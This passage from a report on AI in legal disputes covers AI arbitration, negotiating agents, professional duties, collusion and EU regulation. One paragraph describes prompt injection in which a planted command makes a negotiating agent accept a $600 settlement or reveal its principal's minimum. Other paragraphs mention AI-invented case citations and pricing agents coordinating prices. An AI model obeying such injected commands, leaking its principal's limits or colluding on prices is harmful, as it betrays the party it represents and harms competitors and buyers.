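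2. The AI summarises the claims, the exhibits and the law. The parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. The parties can comment on it, and the human arbitrator sees their comments.
4. The AI sets out the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, such as whether the site manager had authority to order extra work. It then analyses each one, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
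5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary and issues the final version.

The parties see the summaries but not the analysis or the draft award. The contractor can therefore point out a wrong date for the foreman's email in the timeline, but only the arbitrator can catch the AI misreading the contract's clause on extra work before the award is final. Parties in an ordinary arbitration don't normally see a draft either, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) suggests that the new procedure may be more transparent because the parties can correct the summary first.

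Confirming a summary does not show that its contents are true. If Wilson's brief had gone through this procedure, the AI could have summarised her two invented cases accurately, and she could have confirmed that the summary matched her brief. The other side or the arbitrator would still have had to check whether the cases existed.

**Limits and faults.** The tool handles only two-party disputes without witnesses. It also accepts only claims for money and is not available for binding arbitration in California, according to the association's *Release Notes* of July 2026. The notes also list known faults. The system sometimes failed to produce a case summary or an analysis of the key issues, and its overview sometimes wrongly indicated that the claimant had submitted no position statement. The update fixed an earlier fault that had allowed the system to work on the award before it had finished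 analysing the issues.

New software often has faults like these, and an arbitrator who read the original documents would notice most of them. But the promised savings presumably depend on the arbitrator spending less time on each case. A busy arbitrator who read in the overview that the contractor had submitted no argument might not look for one.

Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) reports that the system was trained on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases. It was limited to construction in March 2026, but by the end of the year the association also offered it for other commercial disputes. Its output should therefore reflect how arbitrators deal with late notices and disputed extras. It may be less reliable on a distribution agreement or a software licence, unless the association has added similar material for those fields.

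The system had issued no award by March 2026, four months after its launch, according to Quinn Emanuel. One reason was that both parties have to consent, and once a dispute has begun, each may be suspicious of anything the other proposes.

The association nevertheless advertises "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35%. Faegre Drinker had already reported the same figures in February as the outcome of early testing, so they can't come from disputes the system had decided. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the association also projects that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That is a 40–50% reduction, about twice the advertised 20–25%.

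None of these figures measures the quality of the awards. Data on how often the human arbitrator changes the result in the AI's draft would help, though a very low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that arbitrators approve them too readily. The association could distinguish between the two by giving some cases to a second arbitrator who never sees the draft and comparing the decisions.

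### Rehearsing before the same judge

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association also introduced the Resolution Simulator. One party enters its side of a construction dispute and receives a non-binding simulated decision. According to its announcement, the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator (American Arbitration Association, 2026).

Because AI judges respond to skilful argument, a contractor could gain by revising its position statement until the simulated decision improved. Some revisions would help the arbitrator, such as adding an important invoice that the simulation showed was missing. Others might work only because of the model's biases. If just one side rehearsed, it would have an advantage unrelated to the merits of its claim. If both did, each would put a little effort into trying to outdo the other.

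The simulator's forecasts could also help parties settle, but each simulation starts from one party's submission. If the contractor and the client each describe the dispute in their own favour, both could receive encouraging forecasts, which would leave them further apart.

### Clients who consult chatbots about settlement

In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, published in late 2026, attorneys describe clients' use of AI chatbots as an obstacle to resolving cases. They say it gives clients unrealistic expectations, brings inaccurate or irrelevant case law into the discussion and leads clients to doubt their lawyers' advice more often.

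In these reports, the AI advises a client but does not negotiate. The clients on one or both sides may be getting such advice. A lawyer learns of the advice only if the client mentions it, and by then the client may already believe it.

The settlement model shows when inflated expectations would prevent a deal. In the original roof example, both sides put the contractor's chance of winning at 50% and could settle anywhere between $30,000 and $70,000. If a chatbot persuades the contractor that its chance is 75%, the contractor will want at least $55,000. A deal is still possible but will probably cost the client more. If the client's chatbot also persuades the client that the contractor's chance is only 30%, the client will pay at most $50,000, and the talks will fail. With trial costs of $20,000 a side, only a large disagreement rules out a settlement, so AI is more likely to prevent one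 when it makes both parties more optimistic.

The lawyers who make these complaints have an interest of their own, because a client who questions their advice takes up their time and may challenge their bill. Lawyers are also more likely to remember a client who arrived with a printout of bad chatbot advice than one who used a chatbot to understand an offer and then accepted it. Some clients may be right to doubt their lawyers. A lawyer paid a share of the award, for example, may prefer a quick settlement to a better one that takes another year of work.

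The federal settlement figures provide little evidence about this complaint because they cover self-represented litigants, who have no lawyer to second-guess. The reports describe a plausible problem but do not show how common it is. Law firms could test the claim by comparing how long similar cases took to settle, and for how much, before and after their clients began using chatbots.

### Agents that make the deal themselves

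The best-known procurement agents that close deals themselves are the Pactum systems at Walmart. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues described the Canadian pilot in a 2022 Harvard Business Review article, *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. The software approached 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them, compared with a target of 20%. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the negotiated spending and obtained longer payment terms.

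In Walmart's pilot, AI negotiated only for Walmart, and people at the suppliers typed the replies. Walmart's managers supervised the AI mainly by deciding beforehand what it could offer and accept. Many of the suppliers were too small for a Walmart buyer to negotiate with individually, so the realistic alternative was often no negotiation. The pilot therefore supports the idea that agents make bargaining worthwhile where it used to cost too much.

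The Walmart case is weaker evidence that both sides gained. On a $200,000 contract, a 1.5% discount moves $3,000 from the supplier to Walmart, and later payment also costs the supplier money. Suppliers presumably accepted because they got something in return or wanted to keep Walmart's business, but the agreement rate doesn't show which. Walmart managers co-wrote the article, and they had reason to present the project favourably and could see Walmart's savings more easily than the suppliers' costs.

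In a public demonstration in November 2023, the British company Luminance had its AI negotiate a non-disclosure agreement with proSapient, one of its own customers, CNBC reported. Software represented both sides. It went through the document clause by clause, and when a six-year term conflicted with company policy, it changed the term to three years. The two sides finished within minutes, and people stepped in only to sign.

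The demonstration showed that software could take a contract from first draft to signature, but it was a poor test of opposed agents because one company supplied the software for both sides and was itself one of the parties. A non-disclosure agreement is also among the easiest contracts to negotiate, since both parties usually want one, the terms are fairly standard, and there is no price to settle. The contractor and the client could probably have used such software to agree on who may see the warehouse plans, but to resolve their $100,000 disagreement it would have had to decide how much to concede and when to stop.

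## Professional duties and proposed safeguards

Judge Aycock could fine the four lawyers in the Mississippi case because they had signed the briefs and owed duties to the court, unlike the software that invented the citations. Existing rules govern an AI representative mainly through the person or company using it, which leaves gaps where no lawyer is involved.

### Duties that depend on a licence

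In an opinion on generative AI, the American Bar Association advises that lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's capabilities and limitations but need not become experts. The contractor's lawyer should therefore know that the system can invent cases, and should check its output for them. Lawyers also have a duty of loyalty, so under the usual American rules one firm can't represent the contractor and the contractor's client against each other in the same lawsuit, even if both agree. The decision to settle belongs to the party the lawyer represents, so the lawyer needs that party's authority before letting an agent accept an offer.

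Lawyers' professional duties don't bind a retailer's purchasing software or the company that supplies it. A court can penalise self-represented litigants for false filings, but they have no professional duty of competence.

Rules against unauthorised practice of law limit who can help people without lawyers. They prohibit anyone without a licence from applying legal knowledge to a person's circumstances, and in some states a breach is a felony. Curl and colleagues describe repeated lawsuits over these rules against LegalZoom, which automates legal documents. LegalZoom compensated customers and changed its business model after a 2011 suit in Missouri, then faced further claims in North Carolina, California and New Jersey.

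It is unsettled whether the rules on who can practise law cover AI tools. Some scholars argue that software is not a "person" who can practise law, while New York's bar association has warned that chatbots come close to doing so. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois in March 2026, and the case may clarify AI companies' liability. Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* describes it as a closely watched case about self-representation.

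### When an agent's bargain binds its principal

Contract law has fewer gaps. American law already allows electronic agents to form contracts that no person has reviewed. In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can enact with or without changes. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide.

If the client's agent agrees to pay the contractor $65,000, Article 5 prevents the client from escaping the contract merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes the agent's acceptance to the client, even if the result surprised the client, unless the parties had agreed to attribute it differently.

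Under Article 8, which is optional, the other side can't rely on an agent's action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it. If the contractor's agent offers to settle for $600 instead of $60,000, the client should realise that something has gone wrong. But if the agent accepts $28,000, slightly less than a trial is worth to the contractor, the client has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the settlement probably stands.

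Prompt injection is harder to classify. A client that planted a command making the contractor's agent accept $600 would know that the contractor didn't expect its agent to accept that price. If the command only made the agent reveal the contractor's $30,000 minimum, and the client then offered $31,000, the contractor would get a price it had authorised. Article 8 might not help the contractor in that case, although ordinary rules against fraud could.

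The model law leaves other law to govern claims against the company that supplied the agent. Contracts could cover more of these problems in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 draft of standard terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute had not approved it.

### One provider on both sides

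If a contractor and a client both rent their AI systems from the same company, the arrangement can be seen as similar either to one law firm acting for both or to two lawyers using the same library. The American Bar Association's opinion lists conflicts of interest among the issues that may still arise, but it doesn't settle which comparison is right.

One argument for treating an AI provider like a law firm is that it may hold confidential information from both parties. Tom Hagy, who asks whether conflict rules should extend to AI providers, points out that a lawyer acting for opposing parties could use what one had disclosed against the other. An AI provider might hold a contractor's lowest acceptable price and the client's highest offer on the same servers. The provider also decides how its models behave by default, and it may earn far more from one party than the other. For example, an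 insurer could pay millions of dollars a year for a service that a claimant gets for $20 a month.

On the library view, the provider doesn't advise either side. Each party gives its own instructions, and the two copies need not share any information. UNCITRAL's guide similarly treats automated systems as tools without a will of their own. A strict conflict rule would also be hard to apply. If three providers had equal market shares and parties chose independently, opponents would choose the same provider a third of the time. A wealthy party could also open an account with the best provider to keep its opponent from using that provider.

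Two American rulings from February 2026 differ in a similar way, although they concern confidentiality rather than conflicts. In *Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude were not privileged, so the defendant couldn't withhold them as confidential legal communications. Mondaq's *The Boundaries of AI in Judicial Proceedings from Parties to Lawyers* gives three reasons: Claude is not a lawyer, its terms allowed the provider to train on and disclose what users wrote, and the defendant did not use it to get legal advice. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, another judge held that a self-represented litigant did not lose protection for her litigation materials just because she drafted them with AI. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *The Duty That Shall Not Be Named* says that this court saw AI tools as instruments rather than persons. The National Law Review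 considers this the main difference between the rulings, but notes that the *Warner* judge didn't address ChatGPT's consumer terms.

The provider is more like a library when each party rents a general model, writes its own instructions and has a contract that keeps its data separate, and more like a law firm if it designs the negotiating strategy, retains information from earlier disputes or can read both sides' files. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what the provider does and knows, rather than prohibit every shared model.

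Neither comparison addresses shared mistakes. Two copies of a model could keep every secret and still undervalue the same type of claim, though the similarity measured so far in bidding experiments is small. Conflict-of-interest rules address divided loyalty, so they don't prevent shared errors, such as two independent lawyers learning the same wrong rule from the same textbook.

### Making representation more equal

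**Disclosing the model.** Rules could require parties to tell each other which AI system they use. This might alert a party that it was outmatched. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. But the model's name leaves out much of what matters, since instructions also have large effects on results. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* describes how the advocate Neal Katyal prepared for a tariff case with a customised version of the legal AI Harvey, trained on 25 years of the justices' questions. An opponent who knew only that he was using Harvey would have learned little about that advantage.

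Fuller disclosure would cost more, and lawyers would object to handing over instructions that contain their strategy. Janes (2026), in *AI Opens New Front In Litigation Battles Over Privilege*, reports that opponents are already expected to fight over the confidentiality of AI use. Littler's *Litigating in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to use discovery to identify AI problems on the other side. A disclosure rule intended to reduce inequality could therefore lead to more litigation.

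Guaranteeing everyone an adequate representative has better support. The Pittsburgh awards and the few randomised studies of human lawyers suggest having an advocate helps, and the debate experiments suggest judges do better when someone answers a one-sided argument. None of this evidence comes from giving AI representatives to real litigants. In the contest model, equal representation can also raise total spending, so its benefit is fairer results.

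States could start by relaxing their rules on who may practice law. According to Curl and colleagues, seven states have created a new tier of legal service providers, and ten more are considering it. A more ambitious proposal would let non-lawyers, including AI systems, provide every legal service except representation in court, with negligence suits to discourage bad work.

Arizona and Utah have tested looser rules on who may own or run a legal business. Lawyers and business groups petitioned both states' supreme courts to restrict the programmes. Arizona kept its approach, and authorised providers grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah tightened its requirements, and its total fell from 39 to 11. Utah's regulator had received only 20 complaints, but that is weak evidence of quality because clients often can't tell whether they received good legal help.

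A court or legal aid body could provide the AI agent. If about 70% of the 4 million debt suits recorded in 2013 ended without a response, 2.8 million defendants needed help. At an assumed $20 each, providing agents for all of them would cost $56 million, about 2% of the $2.7 billion that Curl and colleagues report for civil legal aid. The courts would need more money than that to handle the replies.

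Creditors would probably object to paying more to collect valid debts. Defendants might distrust a state-run agent when the state is their opponent, and a mistake in a single public system could affect thousands of cases. In criminal law, *Parity in Practice*, from the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, treats defenders' use of AI as a question of parity and offers a model policy. Such policies could help defenders use AI safely but would not provide the money for it.

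### Keeping the arms race within limits

Courts can limit pages directly or charge for them. The table applies the contest model to the $100,000 roof claim, with even merits and α = 1. Each page costs the contractor $750 and the client $250, plus any fee paid to the court.

| Rule | Pages filed by contractor and client | Contractor's chance | Total paid by both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 25 and 75 | 25% | $37,500 |
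| Limit of 40 pages each | 33 and 40 | 45% | $34,800 |
| Fee of $250 a page | 22 and 44 | 33% | $44,400, including $16,700 in fees |

The 40-page limit works well in this example because it stops the client from using most of its cost advantage and cuts the judge's reading from 100 pages to 73. Real advocates could respond by spending more on each page. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the better AI advocates kept their advantage despite a tight word limit, although word limits did help in Google DeepMind's training experiment. Parties with complicated cases have the strongest objection to a strict limit, because they need space to explain subtle points.

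In a model where both sides have the same costs, a fee for each page filed would lead them to file fewer pages, leaving their total spending unchanged. Part of that spending would go to the court, which could use it to hire staff. This prediction is untested, and a party short of cash might be unable to file even the pages it needed. Fee waivers would protect poor litigants but weaken the limit on their filings.

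**Cost-shifting.** Making the loser pay both sides' costs deters some weak claims, but in the models it leads to more spending in the cases that go ahead. A narrower rule could make a party pay for answers to its own document requests. If a request costs $1 to generate and $50 to answer, a party that pays both costs would make it only if it expected the answer to be worth more than $51. The rule would remove the incentive for the nuisance requests in *LegalSim*. It could also stop an employee from obtaining the documents needed to prove a sound claim against a large company, so judges would need to allow exceptions.

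American federal judges can already appoint neutral experts, whom the parties pay, and "special masters" who supervise parts of a case such as discovery. A master could stop a dispute over AI document searches from turning into a series of motions. Curl and colleagues mainly cite judges and practitioners who favour these case-management methods, so the support is based more on experience than on measurement. Lawyers may resist losing control of the evidence. Congress could make these methods mandatory, but a simple case might not justify the cost.

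More judges would help courts handle the increase in filings, whatever its cause. Yonathan Arbel, whose estimates Curl and colleagues cite, calculates that moving all civil legal aid money to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%, when they might need to double it. Moving the money would also take lawyers away from poor people. Curl and colleagues suggest other sources of funding, such as a tax on investors who fund lawsuits, though those investors would presumably oppose it.

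AI arbitration could ease the load on courts if both parties freely chose it. Curl and colleagues think comparing it with human judging would produce useful evidence on speed, cost and satisfaction. Critics worry about companies imposing arbitration through standard contracts. One scholar argues that federal arbitration law requires a human arbitrator because it uses words such as "he or they". Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that increasing automation is raising new questions under the same law.

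Abramowicz argues in *Law's Cost Disease* that courts should openly recognise how much legal rules depend on the price of legal work. For example, Abramowicz thinks that when judges decide a case without a trial, they often already weigh the cost of a trial against its likely benefit. If they did so explicitly, more cases could go to trial as trials became cheaper.

This would improve access to justice but would not necessarily reduce an arms race. Curl and colleagues fear that judges will also allow more discovery as it gets cheaper. The disagreement is partly about whether AI will reduce the total cost of a case or only the cost of each task. A judge applying Abramowicz's approach should therefore consider the total that the parties and the court will spend, including on the opponent's likely response.

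### Making collusion harder

Competition law is strongest against agents that exchange messages about prices. In the United States and the European Union, the main prohibitions on price-fixing require an agreement or some other coordination between rivals. Two contractors whose agents agreed on a minimum bid could not easily avoid liability by blaming the software. If the agents only learned to match each other's prices, there might be no agreement to prosecute.

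Legislators could prohibit the high prices themselves, whatever caused them. Businesses would reasonably object that they couldn't know in advance which prices were legal. Tran and Yu showed that nearly identical high prices can have different causes, which is another reason for caution.

In an outcome audit, an auditor could run Tran and Yu's forced price-cut test on real bidding agents. But the test requires access to working copies of both systems, and bidders would resist revealing how they set prices. Xu and colleagues found that separate audits can miss coordination, so the auditor would have to examine rivals together. An audit of settlements could compare thousands of similar claims with later court awards to see whether a shared model undervalued the claims.

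Requiring rival bidders to use different providers has weaker support. In Lee's experiments, a mix of two models did not reliably help, though a mix of four did. The rule would also force some parties to use a worse model, reducing one risk by increasing another.

Limiting what bidders see looks more promising, since it brought prices much closer to the competitive level in Keppo and colleagues' tests. A public buyer could delay publication of losing bids, though this would make it somewhat harder for journalists and auditors to look for corruption. The buyer is in a good position to impose such a rule, because a tender platform could require bidders to accept its rules before they took part. Reid and colleagues call an arrangement in which several organisations' agents work under agreed rules "federated governance".

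### Preventing bad bargains

A profit check is a program, separate from the agent, that blocks any deal worse than a set limit. It would have stopped the loss-making contracts that older models accepted in Liang and Xu's tests, if the profit estimates were right. The program costs little to run, but someone has to set the limit. If the contractor's lawyer sets it too high by overestimating the client's chance of winning at trial, the check will reject good settlements. A principal should also hide the limit from the agent where possible, because the other side may get the agent to reveal it.

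Human sign-off can catch mistakes that a fixed limit misses. Pan and colleagues' experiments give some support to requiring it, provided that the person sees the other side's original offers and not just the agent's account of them. Review takes time, and businesses that use agents for thousands of small purchases would object to approving each one. They could let an agent close ordinary deals and require a person's approval above a certain value or when the terms are unusual.

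On 24 June 2026 the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* announced an open standard for recording what agents agreed. Before paying, an agent retrieves the terms and checks them against a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the exact text. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recalculate the code from its copy, and the result won't match the recorded fingerprint if even one word has changed.

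The protocol would help most with large numbers of small transactions, where neither side may have a signed contract. It doesn't test whether a price is fair or whether the agent had authority to accept it, and a fingerprint can't restore a text that both sides have lost. The standard is free, and its founding contributors include Google and IBM, but companies still have to build it into their systems. The announcement reports no disputes that the protocol has helped resolve. The association sells dispute resolution, so it would benefit if more agents' contracts specified arbitration. However, the protocol lets the parties choose another method.

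### European rules for AI that helps decide cases

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI used by judges much more closely than AI used by the parties. It classifies AI that helps courts interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case, as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that systems for parties and their lawyers fall outside this category. The Act's high-risk requirements would therefore apply to a system that drafted the court's decision, but not to one that wrote the contractor's brief.

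*We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2026) explains that the Act's high-risk category also covers AI used in arbitration, because awards bind the parties. The category usually doesn't cover mediation, since the mediator can't impose a result. In the European Commission's examples, a tool that drafts decisions is high-risk, but one that only builds a timeline from the evidence is not. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator does both. If parties used it in the EU, the whole system would probably count as high-risk, because the Commission assesses combined functions together.

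Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight. These could reduce errors by an AI judge. Testing, for example, could include swapping the order in which the two sides are presented. The requirements would do little to offset the advantage of a party that could afford a better advocate. Their application to these systems has been postponed until 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then.

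The Kluwer post supports excluding lawyers but objects that the draft confuses arbitral institutions, which administer cases, with the arbitrators who decide them. This could place compliance duties on the wrong body. The draft also doesn't specify when the rules apply outside the EU. If a French contractor and a Canadian client arbitrate in New York, it is unclear whether one party's location in the EU is enough for the Act to apply.
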